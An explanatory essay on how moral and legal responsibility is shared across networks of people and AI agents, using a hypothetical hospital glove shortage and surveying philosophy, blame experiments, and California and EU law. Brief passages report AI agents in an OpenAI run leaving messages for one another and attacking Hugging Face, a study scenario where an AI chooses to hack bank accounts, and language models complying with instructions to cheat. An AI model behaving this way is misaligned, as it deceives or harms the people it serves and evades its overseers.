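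One of Heersmink's examples shows how responsibility can differ even when the thinking is the same. A navigation team runs a ship onto a rock because a sailor forgot to calibrate his sighting instrument. The sailor, the navigator and the captain may share responsibility. If the instrument had an undetected fault instead, none of them would be responsible, even though they would have worked out the same wrong position in the same way.

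### Responsibility without fault

The philosopher Luciano Floridi also spreads responsibility across a network, but his account does not require the network to be an agent. *Faultless responsibility* (Floridi, 2016) covers harms that result from actions that are neither good nor bad in themselves. Ethicists usually judge what an agent intended, but Alice and Bob may intend different things and together cause a harm that neither intended. Floridi therefore first asks whether the people or surroundings that the network affects are better or worse off. If they are worse off, he holds every agent whose action helped to cause the harm fully responsible by default, whatever it intended.

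Floridi models this allocation of responsibility on the training of neural networks. Signals pass forward through the network to produce an answer, and if the answer is wrong, backpropagation works backwards from the error to adjust the connections that produced it. Similarly, responsibility passes back from a harm to everyone who contributed to it. Floridi also draws on strict liability and the logical idea of common knowledge, meaning something everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows.

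Heersmink describes one of Floridi's earlier examples, in which a bank donates £15 to charity when a customer opens a certain credit card account, another £2.50 if the customer uses the card within six months, and £0.25 for every £100 spent. A customer who spends £1,000 therefore generates £20, which does little alone but a great deal when many customers do the same. Heersmink objects that these donations merely add up, whereas the most interesting distributed systems produce something their members could not produce separately. The glove shortage suits Floridi's theory better because the hospitals' agents reacted to one another.

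The proposal would be useful for preventing the next shortage, because Ana, Ben and all ten hospitals would have to consider what they could change, and nobody could refuse by pointing to their good intentions. But it is far too broad as an account of blame. It would make Ana fully responsible, along with the nurses on the busy ward whose need for gloves started the chain. It also leaves out a useful feature of back propagation, which changes each connection according to how much it affected the error. Kiener's account of answerability is narrower because it covers only people who were already obliged to guard against that type of harm.

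### Joining in a wrong

Other philosophers begin with what each person did and ask how it connects that person to what everyone did. For Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), the connection is an intention to take part. *Interconnected Blameworthiness* (Collins and de Haan, 2021) explains that on Kutz's principle, anyone who intentionally takes part in a group's wrong is accountable for everything the group does in pursuing it, even if their own contribution made no difference. The principle makes an exception for actions that go beyond any reasonable understanding of the shared goal.

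Under Kutz's principle, Chen and Dana are both accountable for the clinic's closure if they agree to take its gloves, even if the order would have gone through without Dana's approval. Nobody was complicit in the original shortage, because nobody intended to take part in anything wrong. Eli is also blameless under the principle, since he thought he was helping a delivery firm.

Collins and de Haan think Kutz's principle sometimes makes people responsible for too much. In their example, three adult siblings set out to protect the youngest member of the family from a bully. Two of them tell the bully off, but the eldest beats him up, which the others neither expected nor would have supported. The beating is still a plausible way of pursuing their shared goal, so the principle makes all three accountable for it.

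Collins and de Haan would instead ask how far the members of a group share intentions, how much they influence one another, and how much they know about these shared intentions and influences. If all three connections are as strong as possible, each member is blameworthy for the entire harm. If the connections are absent, each is blameworthy only for their own contribution. In between, each is blameworthy for their own contribution and some of what the others did. What someone is to blame for is separate from how much blame they deserve. A person who contributes to a genocide may be blameworthy only for their own part in it, and still deserve far more blame than someone who is blameworthy for the whole of a wallet theft.

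This approach suits agent networks because some members are much more closely connected than others. Chen and Dana know each other's jobs and can talk, while Ana has never heard of them. Collins and de Haan point out that large companies often try to keep junior staff ignorant of the harm the company does, which limits what those employees are to blame for. In an agent network, contributors can be ignorant of one another without anyone planning it.

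### Small contributions and strangers who could organise

A contributor might also say that their own part was too small to matter. The philosopher Derek Parfit addressed this excuse in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by imagining a thousand torturers, each of whom presses a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to notice. Together they cause agony. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no noticeable difference on its own. Climate change raises a similar problem, which Francis calls the problem of collective impact in *Responsibility for Climate Change* (2020).

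Dana's contribution to the glove shortage was sizable. Her hospital ordered 100 boxes more than usual, which is a week's supply for another hospital. If the distributor fills orders as they arrive, seven orders of 200 boxes could use up all 1,400 and leave three hospitals with nothing. She would be wrong to say that one order made no difference. Her ignorance is a better excuse. Parfit's principle applies to people who know that enough others will act in the same way to cause harm, as his torturers do, and Dana did not know what the others were doing.

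Strangers can also be at fault for what they fail to do together. In a 1970 article, the philosopher Virginia Held imagined subway passengers who watch one man kill another, although a few of them together could easily have stopped him. Held argued that such a group can be responsible for failing to act when the right action is obvious. In another of her cases, passers-by disagree about how to free a man from a collapsed building. They may be to blame for failing to organise themselves well enough to choose a rescue plan, even if they are not to blame for failing to carry out any particular one. Björnsson, in *Collective responsibility and collective obligations without collective moral agents*, notes that people often blame groups in this way, as when they blame divorced parents for failing to maintain a reasonable relationship.

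Before the first shortage, the ten hospitals had no reason to think they needed to organise. If the distributor then explains to all of them what went wrong, they have a reason, and they could agree to tell one another when an unusually large order comes from a single busy ward. If the same shortage happens the following year because nobody suggested this, Held's argument gives a reason to blame the people who could easily have suggested it.

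Iris Marion Young cared more about what people should do next than about whom to blame. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she describes Sandy, a single mother who faces homelessness because she cannot find an affordable home within reach of her job. Her landlord, employer and city planners may all have followed the rules. Young calls Sandy's situation a structural injustice. Under her "social connection model", people whose ordinary actions help sustain the injustice are not to blame for it, but they share a responsibility to work together to change it. How much each should do depends on their power, how much they benefit, their interest in change, and their ability to act with others.

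One week without gloves is not a structural injustice, but shortages would come closer to one if fast purchasing agents at large hospitals regularly bought up supplies before small clinics could order. On Young's model, Ben would then have much of the responsibility for changing this because he can change the agents, and so would the large hospitals because they benefit from full storerooms. The small clinics would share the responsibility because they have the greatest interest in change. In the book's foreword, Martha Nussbaum objects that people who have a duty to change something and never do it eventually deserve blame. She is right about anyone who knew of the duty and had a fair chance to act on it.

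In *Moral Responsibility in Complex Hybrid Intelligence Systems*, Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues apply a similar idea to networks of people and AI. They observe that most accounts of collective responsibility require members to know that they belong to the group, to intend the outcome together and to contribute to it. People in a large hybrid network may contribute without meeting the other two conditions. Lyreskog and colleagues therefore treat responsibility as a relation in which one particular party owes it to another to see that something happens. They give duties about the future more weight than blame for the past.

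It helps to ask to whom each duty is owed. Dana has a duty to the hospital to read its orders, and Ben has a duty to his customers to test his agent. But Lyreskog and colleagues give no method for deciding how much each person must do, and emphasizing the future could be too lenient on someone who ignored a clear warning. Victims may want to know who ignored it as well as how the system will improve.

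### A higher standard of care

*With group power comes great (individual) responsibility* (Miller, 2021) argues that when a group does harm and no one seems responsible, particular people usually are. People can do more harm in a group than alone, and the consequences of their actions are harder to foresee, so they have to take more care. A driver who buys one spare part can ignore a one-in-a-million chance that it will fail dangerously, but a manufacturer that buys a million should expect about one dangerous failure.

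Miller imagines a car company in which three engineers review a cheap ignition switch. One thinks it is unsafe, but company policy is to vote and send the board a single report. The board approves the switch, and six drivers die. In a second version, the engineer who objected keeps warning managers and colleagues, writes to the board, publishes a blog post and is demoted as a result. Miller argues that spreading the company's blame over all its employees would be unfair to her, and instead blames people such as the senior engineer, who did not reconsider his conclusion, and those who designed a process that hid her objection from the board.

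Miller uses "caretaker responsibility" for the duty to design and maintain such processes, which falls on people with enough knowledge and authority to change them. A mailroom clerk who knows nothing about the switch and could not influence the decision is not to blame at all.

The argument reduces the number of cases in which nobody is to blame, but it cannot eliminate them. A higher standard makes no difference if even an unusually careful person would have found no sign of danger. The argument is most persuasive when someone could have seen the whole pattern and did not look.

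### What the four people could do

The theories disagree partly because they emphasize different facts about a contributor. The table shows what each of the four contributors could do about the original shortage.

| Person | What they could know beforehand | What they could control or refuse | What they could monitor | What they could repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Which figures her tool shows and what they mean | The tool's design, but not any order | Requests to the tool, if it runs on her server | Explain unusual orders or stop showing them |
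| Ben | How the agent reacts to those figures, and that ten hospitals use it | The agent's rules | Orders from all ten hospitals, if they allow it | Update every agent at once |
| Chen | How the agent behaves at one hospital | Whether to use the agent, its settings and who approves its orders | One hospital's orders | Change the settings, stop the agent or contact other hospitals |
| Dana | The content of each order and the reason for it | Any single order | The orders on her screen | Refuse an order or report a worrying pattern to Chen |

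### Dana and Chen

Dana had the last chance to stop her hospital's order, but she knew the least about the wider pattern. In the original case, she read a sensible order with a true reason and approved it. She owes the hospital an explanation if it asks for one, but she does not deserve blame. Kutz's and Parfit's principles support this verdict, but Floridi would hold her fully responsible by default, and Hanson would assign responsibility to a combination that included her.

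If Dana approved that order unread, she neglected her job, but she is not to blame for the shortage, since reading the order would not have revealed the danger. But in the clinic case, the distributor had warned every buyer. If the warning appeared with the order and Dana had time to read it, she shares the blame for the clinic's closure even if she never looked at it.

Cañas (2022) argues in *AI and Ethics When Human Beings Collaborate With AI Agents* that when two agents work together, each is responsible for what the other does only if they supervise one another, and that how responsible they are depends on how well they supervise. Taken literally, this would let Dana escape responsibility by paying no attention. It is better to ask whether she had a real chance to supervise the agent. Cañas gives reason to doubt that approvers often have that chance, citing a study by Kyriakidis and colleagues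 in which nearly all of the 12 experts named people's poor ability to monitor machines as the main problem with automation.

Whether Dana has a real chance to catch the agent's mistakes depends largely on Chen, who decided to use the agent and arranged for someone to approve its orders. If Chen sends her so many orders that she has only 14 seconds for each, Chen is more to blame than she is for the mistakes she misses. On Miller's account, giving her so little time is a failure of caretaker responsibility.

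Chen is also responsible for having handed the task to a machine. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, describes a care home that uses robots to help residents stand up. Experts helped make the robots safe, but a robot wrenches a resident's shoulders when he expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside. Porter argues that the injury is still attributable to the people who delegated the task, including those at the home and those who designed and approved the robot. They are blameworthy if they were negligent, if they weighed the risks without considering moral values, or if their purpose did not justify the risk.

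By this standard, the glove shortage is partly attributable to Chen, but Chen may not be to blame. Saving staff time and keeping wards supplied are good reasons to use a purchasing agent, and someone at one hospital could not easily have foreseen a shortage across ten. Chen would be to blame if Chen had ignored a warning from Ben, or had told the agent to build up stock regardless of the effect on other buyers. In the clinic case, such an instruction could make Chen more to blame than Dana.

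### Ben

Ben takes no part in deciding this week's order, but he has the most to answer for. He was the only one of the four who knew both how the agent would react to a large order and that ten hospitals were using it. He could have run ten copies of it against one simulated distributor to see what happened when a single hospital doubled its order. Ben sells purchasing software, and supply managers have long known that buyers who fear a shortage tend to order more than they need, so he had reason to check for this.

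Ben should also take more care because he has ten customers. If one weekly order in a thousand goes badly wrong, a single hospital will see a bad order about once every 19 years. The ten hospitals place 520 orders a year, so Ben should expect a bad one about every two years. That calculation treats each hospital separately, so it leaves out the danger that they will react to one another, which he could have found only by testing them together.

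On Kutz's account, Ben was not complicit in a wrong, because he did not intentionally join in one. On Miller's account, he is to blame if he never ran the test, because he had the knowledge and authority to discover the problem. Miller's verdict is more convincing, because the charge against Ben is carelessness, and he could have been careless without acting jointly with anyone. If he ran reasonable tests and they revealed nothing, he may be blameless, but he still ought to correct the agent once he learns of the problem.

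OpenAI's staff were in a position more like Ben's than Dana's, because they could watch many agents at once, change the test and stop it. By late June, some of them also knew that agents in an earlier run had been leaving messages for one another. That knowledge gave them a reason to find out what else the agents might do together, even though it wasn't enough to predict the attack on Hugging Face in detail.

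### Ana, and when it is innocent to publish a tool

Ana's tool gave correct figures and did what she said it would. Floridi's default makes her fully responsible for the shortage because those figures helped cause it. Under Kutz's principle, she has nothing to answer for because she did not take part in any wrong. Miller's argument falls between the two. Ana does not belong to any of the hospitals, but her duty of care grows with the number of people her tool can affect. She should make sure that the figures are accurate and that users can understand them, but she does not have to predict everything that other people's agents might do with them.

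Publishing a tool is generally innocent if most of its likely uses are harmless, its author knows of no specific plan to misuse it, and she has dealt with any dangers a reasonable check would reveal. The more general the tool, the less its author can foresee about any one use. Someone who publishes a program for reading web pages can hardly imagine all the agents that might use it. But Ana's tool reports a single medical distributor's stock, so she could guess that most of its users would be buying medical supplies.

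Knowing that someone may misuse the tool does not by itself make Ana responsible, since almost anything useful can be misused. But suppose a trader tells her he uses it to find supplies that are running low, then buys what is left and sells it to desperate clinics at five times the price. If she adds a feature to help him do this faster, she is taking part in his scheme and shares the blame for what follows. If she only leaves the tool online, she may still not be to blame under Kutz's principle, because she has not joined him. However, she now knows about a particular harm that she could help prevent, so if she can easily block his access, she needs a good reason not to.

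Whether Ana was to blame for the first shortage depends on what she knew or should have known at the time, but what she learns later changes what she should do next. Once the distributor explains that a single large order set off the shortage, she can no longer assume that her display of recent orders is harmless. She could show a monthly average instead, or note when an unusually large order reflects one hospital's temporary need. If she does nothing and a second shortage follows, she may deserve some of the blame for it, even though the tool has not changed.

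How much she has to do depends on how much control she still has. If the tool runs on her own server, she can change it for everyone. If the hospitals run copies of her code on their own computers, she cannot change those copies and may only have to issue a clear public warning.

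## How people assign blame and behave when they share a task with AI

Ben may have more to answer for than Dana, even though she approves an order and he never sees one. People who hear about a harm do not always judge it that way. Psychologists have tested whom observers blame when people and AI systems cause harm together, and whether working through a machine makes people feel less responsible or act less responsibly.

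### Whom observers blame

Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, ran three studies with 628 people in total. Participants read stories about driving, medicine and military decisions in which a person and a machine acted independently and both contributed to a harm. In the first two studies, they blamed an agent that broke a norm more than one that followed it, and the difference was about the same for machines as for people. In the third, more blame for one agent meant less for the other. Participants treated responsibility somewhat like a fixed amount to be divided, though Zimmerman may be right that it is not one.

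Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, found a larger difference between people and machines. In the basic story, a user asks an AI system to make money, and the AI decides to do so by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated how much each had caused the losses, deserved blame and could have foreseen the result. They rated each agent on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so the two scores did not have to sum to 100. In the first study, with 50 people, the AI scored 78 for blame and the user 45. Later studies changed who chose the goal and the method, and then swapped the roles.

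| Story | Cause: human | Cause: AI | Blame: human | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human tells AI to hack banks, and it does | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Human asks AI for money, and it decides to hack banks | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI decides by itself to seek money and to hack banks | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |
| AI tells human to hack banks, and the human does | 84 | 56 | 87 | 57 |
| AI asks human for money, and the human decides to hack banks | 93 | 27 | 94 | 26 |

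An AI that obeyed an order to hack scored 47 for blame, compared with 87 for a human who obeyed the same order. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people think an AI is less free to refuse. But once the AI had chosen the method, letting it also choose the goal made no significant difference.

The user who made only a harmless request for money scored 50 for blame, while an AI that made the same request of a human scored 26. So Chen might get a good deal of blame if the purchasing agent found a harmful way to follow a harmless instruction.

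One further study added the AI's developer to the story, who had either ignored a test showing that the AI could attack banks or failed to run such tests. Participants judged the developer harshly in both cases. Their ratings of the AI hardly changed, but they judged the user less severely than participants in the earlier study had, even in a version where the user was also at fault for leaving the AI unsupervised. In another study, Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, the user's blame score fell from 50 to 28.

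If that pattern holds for longer chains, observers might blame each person in a large network very little, simply because the story has so many parts. But the evidence is weaker than the size of the drop suggests, because Carro and Lagnado compared separately recruited groups. The participants who read about the split AI were also nearly eight years older on average than those in the earlier study.

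### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a complex system fails, despite having little control over it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) discusses her example of Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way that its certification recognised, so only the pilots were left to blame. The paper describes the same risk for a nurse whose job is to check a medical chatbot, since people may blame her for missing its bad advice rather than blame the chatbot for giving it.

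In a study described in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, almost 5,000 people judged accidents in which a human and an automated driver shared control of a car. When both made mistakes, respondents blamed the human more. Meier and colleagues found no such bias, perhaps because the machines in their study acted independently, whereas people may expect a driver who shares control to correct the car.

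*In the loop, out of sync* (2026) reports two experiments, with 780 participants in total, on a case much like Dana's, in which a hospital's AI system wrongly gives a patient low priority and the patient dies. Participants rated the responsibility of the AI, a nurse, the IT staff who designed the system and the board that commissioned it. They held the nurse about equally responsible whether the system needed her approval for each decision or she only had to step in when necessary. Their ratings of her changed sharply only when she had no part in the decision.

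The second experiment also varied whether the system was properly designed for human control. In a proper design, the system had to respond to the reasons people consider decisive, and someone had to understand its abilities and limits. When the design did not meet these requirements, participants assigned more responsibility to the IT staff and the board, but no less to the nurse. On this evidence, an inquiry that exposed Chen's bad arrangements would increase Chen's blame without reducing Dana's.

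Blame can also fall on the victim. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four cases, which included a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice and a loss of data. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself, and 36% of them gave some to the AI. The researchers then told everyone that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. When participants had blamed the AI, they moved some of that blame to the victim or the user 27% to 73% of the time, depending on how the researchers counted these shifts.

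Because the shares of blame had to total 100%, somebody had to receive the AI's share, and it is worrying that the company often did not receive all of it. But an experiment of this kind cannot show by itself that the blame is unfair. A nurse who had time to spot an obvious mistake may deserve the blame, while one who had 14 seconds for each decision probably does not. Elish's idea concerns the second nurse, so to test it, researchers would need to vary how much time and information the nurse had.

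### Feeling responsible beside a machine

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found in four experiments with 1,801 people that participants tended to blame themselves rather than the machine, even when their own reputation was at stake. In most versions, participants imagined working at a bank in a team of two, with either a colleague or an AI system, and learned that an audit had held their team responsible for a serious lending error. They then divided the responsibility on a scale where 100 meant it was all theirs.

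In the first experiment, participants took an average of 48 points of responsibility when their teammate was an AI and 41 when it was a person. In a later experiment, the averages were 59 and 48. Observers judging other people's teams also gave more responsibility to a human paired with an AI. Nyilasy and colleagues found that people saw the AI as having less freedom to act, which statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect among observers. However, participants faced no consequences for accepting blame for an imaginary loan, and an employee who might lose her job could answer differently.

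People feel less responsible when an AI system leaves them only one option. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen showed six possible actions each time, but for some participants an AI system had disabled all except four, two or one. The researchers rigged the last flight to crash whatever participants chose. Participants with one available action felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else, but those with two felt about as responsible as those with six.

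Participants offered one action could also reject it, but they did so in only about 3% of decisions. A formal right to refuse therefore did little to make them feel responsible. Dana has much the same choice, since she can approve or refuse the agent's order. She might feel more responsible if she had to choose between two sensible quantities. This would help only if the choice were real, because a hospital could also add a useless option to make her feel responsible for a decision she did not control.

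In psychology, the "sense of agency" is the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the world. It includes an instinctive feeling and a reflective judgement, and the two can differ. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) reports that people have no instinctive sense of agency over the results of commands they give to a computer. So someone might know that they set an AI agent to work but not feel that the agent's actions were their own.

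Interviews with people who build AI companions suggest something similar. In *A Life of Its Own* (2026), participants understood the mechanisms they had set up but still experienced their agents as independent others. One had set up a monitoring program to feed observations to her companion, but she still felt that the companion was expressing itself. People may become attached to companions, so Ben might not feel the same way about purchasing software.

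MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* argues that AI weakens what the philosopher Hans Jonas called the sense of responsibility, thinking ahead about how one's actions will affect others. In its study of drivers of self-driving cars, those who trusted the system more were less likely to stay aware of their surroundings. Drivers generally said they accepted responsibility, but their sense of agency did not significantly influence whether they intended to take back control in an emergency. These findings are better evidence that trust reduces attention than that it reduces how responsible people feel. The difference matters for someone like Dana, who could sincerely accept responsibility for every order and still stop reading them.

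### Cheating through a machine

In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues measured people's behaviour, not only their reported feelings. Their 13 experiments mostly used a simple honesty test in which participants saw the results of ten die rolls and received one US cent for each point they reported. An honest person would make 35 cents on average, and someone who reported ten sixes would make 60.

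In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine report them. How they instructed the machine made a large difference.

| How the participant reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | About 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
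| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study let 801 people choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed nearly the same pattern. Köbis and colleagues explain the results by arguing that people find it morally harder to cheat when they have to spell out the lie, as in "report a six when the die shows a two", than when they can turn a dial towards profit and leave the machine to work out how to get it. This is plausible, but when the researchers asked participants about their moral emotions, they found no clear pattern. The experiments therefore show that vague instructions led to more cheating, but not that people felt less responsible.

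Vague instructions are common in agent networks because people use agents to avoid spelling out every step. Chen would probably hesitate to write "take the gloves that the dialysis clinic needs", but an instruction to build up stock could have the same result without Chen ever having to think about the clinic.

Köbis and colleagues then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. Participants asked for about as much cheating from people as from machines. In a similar experiment on tax, participants intended machines to declare 83% of their income and people to declare 85%, a small but statistically significant difference. The language models followed instructions to cheat fully much more often than people did. People carried out only about 25% to 40% of these instructions across both tasks, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models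 carried out about 95% in the die task and 60% in the tax task.

The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may refuse more often. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the user's instructions worked best, and general reminders about honesty were less effective. The result still matters for organisations that replace clerks with machines. A clerk might well refuse if Chen told them to take the clinic's last gloves, and an organisation that automates the job loses the chance that its own staff will stop it.

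### From what people attribute to what they ought to

The philosopher Hyungrae Noh uses experiments like these to argue for sharing responsibility between people and AI in *Folk Understanding of Artificial Moral Agency* (2025). Noh pooled earlier psychological studies and found that people treat some AI systems as moral agents even when they do not think the systems are conscious or have free will. People also assign some responsibility to users, programmers and manufacturers, including those whose contributions they do not consider wrong.

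Noh develops the argument in *Beyond the Responsibility Gap*, a paper in the journal *Topoi* that EEJournal announced in *Pusan National University Study Reveals a Shared Responsibility*. If responsibility depends on the role something plays in a network, and not on intention or awareness, both people and machines can have some. Noh does not treat the network as a collective agent, but gives each participant duties that fit its role, such as monitoring, correcting or withdrawing a system. These duties can fall on people who did nothing wrong. The proposal resembles Floridi's faultless responsibility, and Noh adds evidence about ordinary judgement to support it.

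Evidence about how people assign blame doesn't show who deserves it. If most people blamed the victim of a cloned-voice fraud, that would not make her blameworthy. People's judgements can also conflict with their own beliefs. In LMU's *People hold smart AI assistants responsible for outcomes*, 940 people judged drivers who used a navigation aid. Participants insisted that AI assistants were only tools, yet held them partly responsible for what the drivers did, and more so when things went well. They did not treat an aid without AI this way. Either their view of the tools or their view of responsibility seems to need revising, and a survey cannot show which.

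Ordinary judgements matter when an argument depends on them. Matthias claimed that our sense of justice requires someone to be responsible for what a learning machine does, which is partly a claim about what people feel. Public attitudes also affect whether a rule will work, because people may ignore one that seems arbitrary. Noh's evidence can therefore help show that people would accept shared duties of repair. But whether Ana deserves blame for a correct stock figure still depends on what she knew and could have done.

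### From pairs to networks

In most of these experiments, people judged a short story or imagined themselves in one, and most participants came from a few rich English-speaking countries. The stories usually had one person and one AI system, and none had more than four parties. Köbis and colleagues note that they did not study teams of people and machines. None of these experiments tested a case like the glove shortage, in which many sensible decisions add up to a harm. A useful experiment would present the shortage with two, ten or a hundred hospitals and test whether observers blame Dana less as the number grows.

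In none of these studies did researchers tell contributors that they belong to a larger intelligence and then measure the effect. Nyilasy and colleagues come closest, but all their participants read about a team, and only the teammate varied. A proper test would give all approvers the same orders to check, tell half the approvers that they are part of a collective mind, and count how many bad orders each half approves.

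Existing results allow opposite predictions about how much care approvers will take. They might take more if being in a system with machines reminds them that they are the ones free to refuse, or less because believing in a larger mind gives them something else to blame. The psychologist Minjoo Joo tested a related idea in three studies of real-life wrongdoing involving AI, and found that people who saw a humanlike mind in an AI system blamed it more and the humans involved less.

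## How the law assigns liability across a network

If people who see a mind in an AI system blame the humans around it less, companies have a reason to present their systems as having minds. Air Canada tried something similar. Its chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was flying to his grandmother's funeral, that he could claim a discount after booking. The airline refused to pay and argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee recounts in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). The airline was responsible for all the information on its website, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether the chatbot had a mind.

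Courts often infer what people intended from what they did, and they can treat employees' knowledge as the company's. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework by Daniel Gervais and John Nay that treats whether something is a legal person separately from whom the law attributes its actions to. A court can therefore treat an order placed by a hospital's AI purchasing agent as the hospital's own without deciding whether the agent is a legal person or whether the network around it thinks.

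Liability still requires a legal ground and a victim. Suppose Dana's hospital ordered last in the second week of the glove shortage and received no gloves, so it postponed an operation on a patient, Fay, whose condition became permanently worse. Her chances of compensation depend on whom she sues and under which legal rule. The details vary by country, but the main rules are similar in much of the world.

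### Claiming for the glove shortage

**Negligence.** Fay must show that someone had a duty to take care not to injure her, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused her a foreseeable kind of injury. Her hospital clearly has such a duty, but Dana approved a sensible order, so Fay would need to show that the hospital was careless in some other way, such as by keeping no emergency stock. Against Ben's company, she could argue that a careful builder would have tested ten copies of the agent together. She would also have to show that the test would have revealed the problem and that Ben could have fixed it in time.

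Fay's case against the other hospitals is much weaker. A claimant usually has to show that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. The nine hospitals ahead of Dana's ordered 1,700 boxes in total, and the distributor had 1,400. Even if three of them had each ordered 100 fewer boxes, Dana's hospital would still have received nothing. Some courts avoid this difficulty by asking whether each defendant was a substantial factor in the harm. But Fay would still have to show that the other hospitals were careless and had a duty to consider patients they had never met.

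Under product liability law, Fay must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but she does not have to prove that anyone was careless. Ben's agent might be defective even though it worked as he designed it, because it mistook one busy ward for a general shortage. Her case would be stronger if a safer design was available, such as one that used average orders over a month. Ana's tool is harder to call defective, since its figures were correct.

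American courts have not settled when software counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a chatbot and a teenager's death, a federal court in Florida let several claims about the chatbot's design go ahead. According to Lee and colleagues, the court did not decide whether the chatbot was conscious or a legal person.

Under **vicarious liability**, an employer must pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. To claim from the hospital under this rule, Fay needs an employee who did wrong. Dana did not, so the claim fails. In the clinic case, however, the hospital could be liable if a court found that Dana was careless in approving the order.

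An AI agent is not an employee, and the law does not treat it as capable of committing a wrong. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes dividing these cases by how people use the agent. If they use it purely as a tool, the ordinary rules for defective products apply. If they plan the work together with it, courts should use the test for independent contractors, which depends on how much control the hirer keeps. Under that test, Chen's hospital would more likely be liable for an agent if it closely controlled the agent's settings. That could discourage the hospital from supervising agents unless it had a separate duty to do so.

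Under **joint and several liability**, once Fay has proved that several parties are liable for the same injury and nobody can separate their contributions, she can collect all her damages from any one of them. Suppose a court awards her $100,000 and puts Ben's company's share at 60% and the hospital's at 40%. She can collect the full amount from the hospital, which can then seek $60,000 from Ben's company. If Ben's company is bankrupt, the hospital bears that $60,000 loss. Where each defendant owes only its own share, Fay would bear it instead. In California, defendants are jointly and severally liable for economic losses such as medical bills, but each pays only its own share for pain and suffering.

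If Ben ran reasonable tests and found nothing, his care would defeat a negligence claim, so product liability is probably Fay's best option. If the agent was not defective, she may receive nothing, even if the network clearly caused her injury.

### California's ban on blaming the machine

California now bars the argument that Air Canada tried. Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026 as *Civil Code section 1714.46*, applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. They may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

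The technology industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed an early version of the law because they feared courts would read it as barring any evidence about what an AI system did. Legislators then added a passage that preserves every other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. The law does not make anyone strictly liable, and the claimant still has to prove her case.

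The ban's immediate effect is therefore small. The Senate committee that reviewed the bill knew of no defendant who had succeeded by blaming an AI system. But the ban covers the whole chain from the model's developer to the hospital, so neither Ben's company nor Chen's hospital could use the agent's independence as a defense, though each could still blame the other.

A company cannot defend itself by saying that its agent acted autonomously, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. Courts will find these defenses hard to separate because both may rest on the same facts. Matthias's argument that nobody can predict a learning machine, for example, might support a defense based on foresight even though it would fail as one based on the machine's independence. McCabe reports in *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?* that courts have not yet fully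 tested how existing law applies to AI, particularly where intent and knowledge are hard to prove.

The ban may not apply to Ana. The law defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and a program that only looks up stock figures does not obviously do that. If the ban does not apply, she could argue that Ben's agent caused the shortage by itself, though she would have little need to if her figures were correct.

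### European rules in December 2026

The European Union has separate laws for preventing harm and for compensating victims. Its AI Act, which is meant to prevent harm, gives duties to providers, who develop AI systems or have them developed and put them on the market, and to deployers, who use them in their work. Artificial Impact's *Who's accountable when your AI model is wrong?* summarises each group's duties for systems the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must test and document their systems and make sure the systems keep logs. Deployers must use the systems as intended, monitor them and assign competent people with enough authority to oversee them. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system or sells it under its own name can take on the provider's duties.

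Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, days before the high-risk rules were due to start. According to the trade association Leaseurope (2026), the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into other products.

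Even then, the high-risk rules would probably not cover Ben's agent. The stand-alone category includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and ordering gloves does not clearly fall under any of these. The rule that overseers need enough authority would suit Dana's job, but her hospital would not have to follow it.

The AI Act also leaves compensation to other laws. The European Commission had proposed an AI Liability Directive to deal with some of the gaps, but formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, 2026). A negligence claim therefore still depends on national law.

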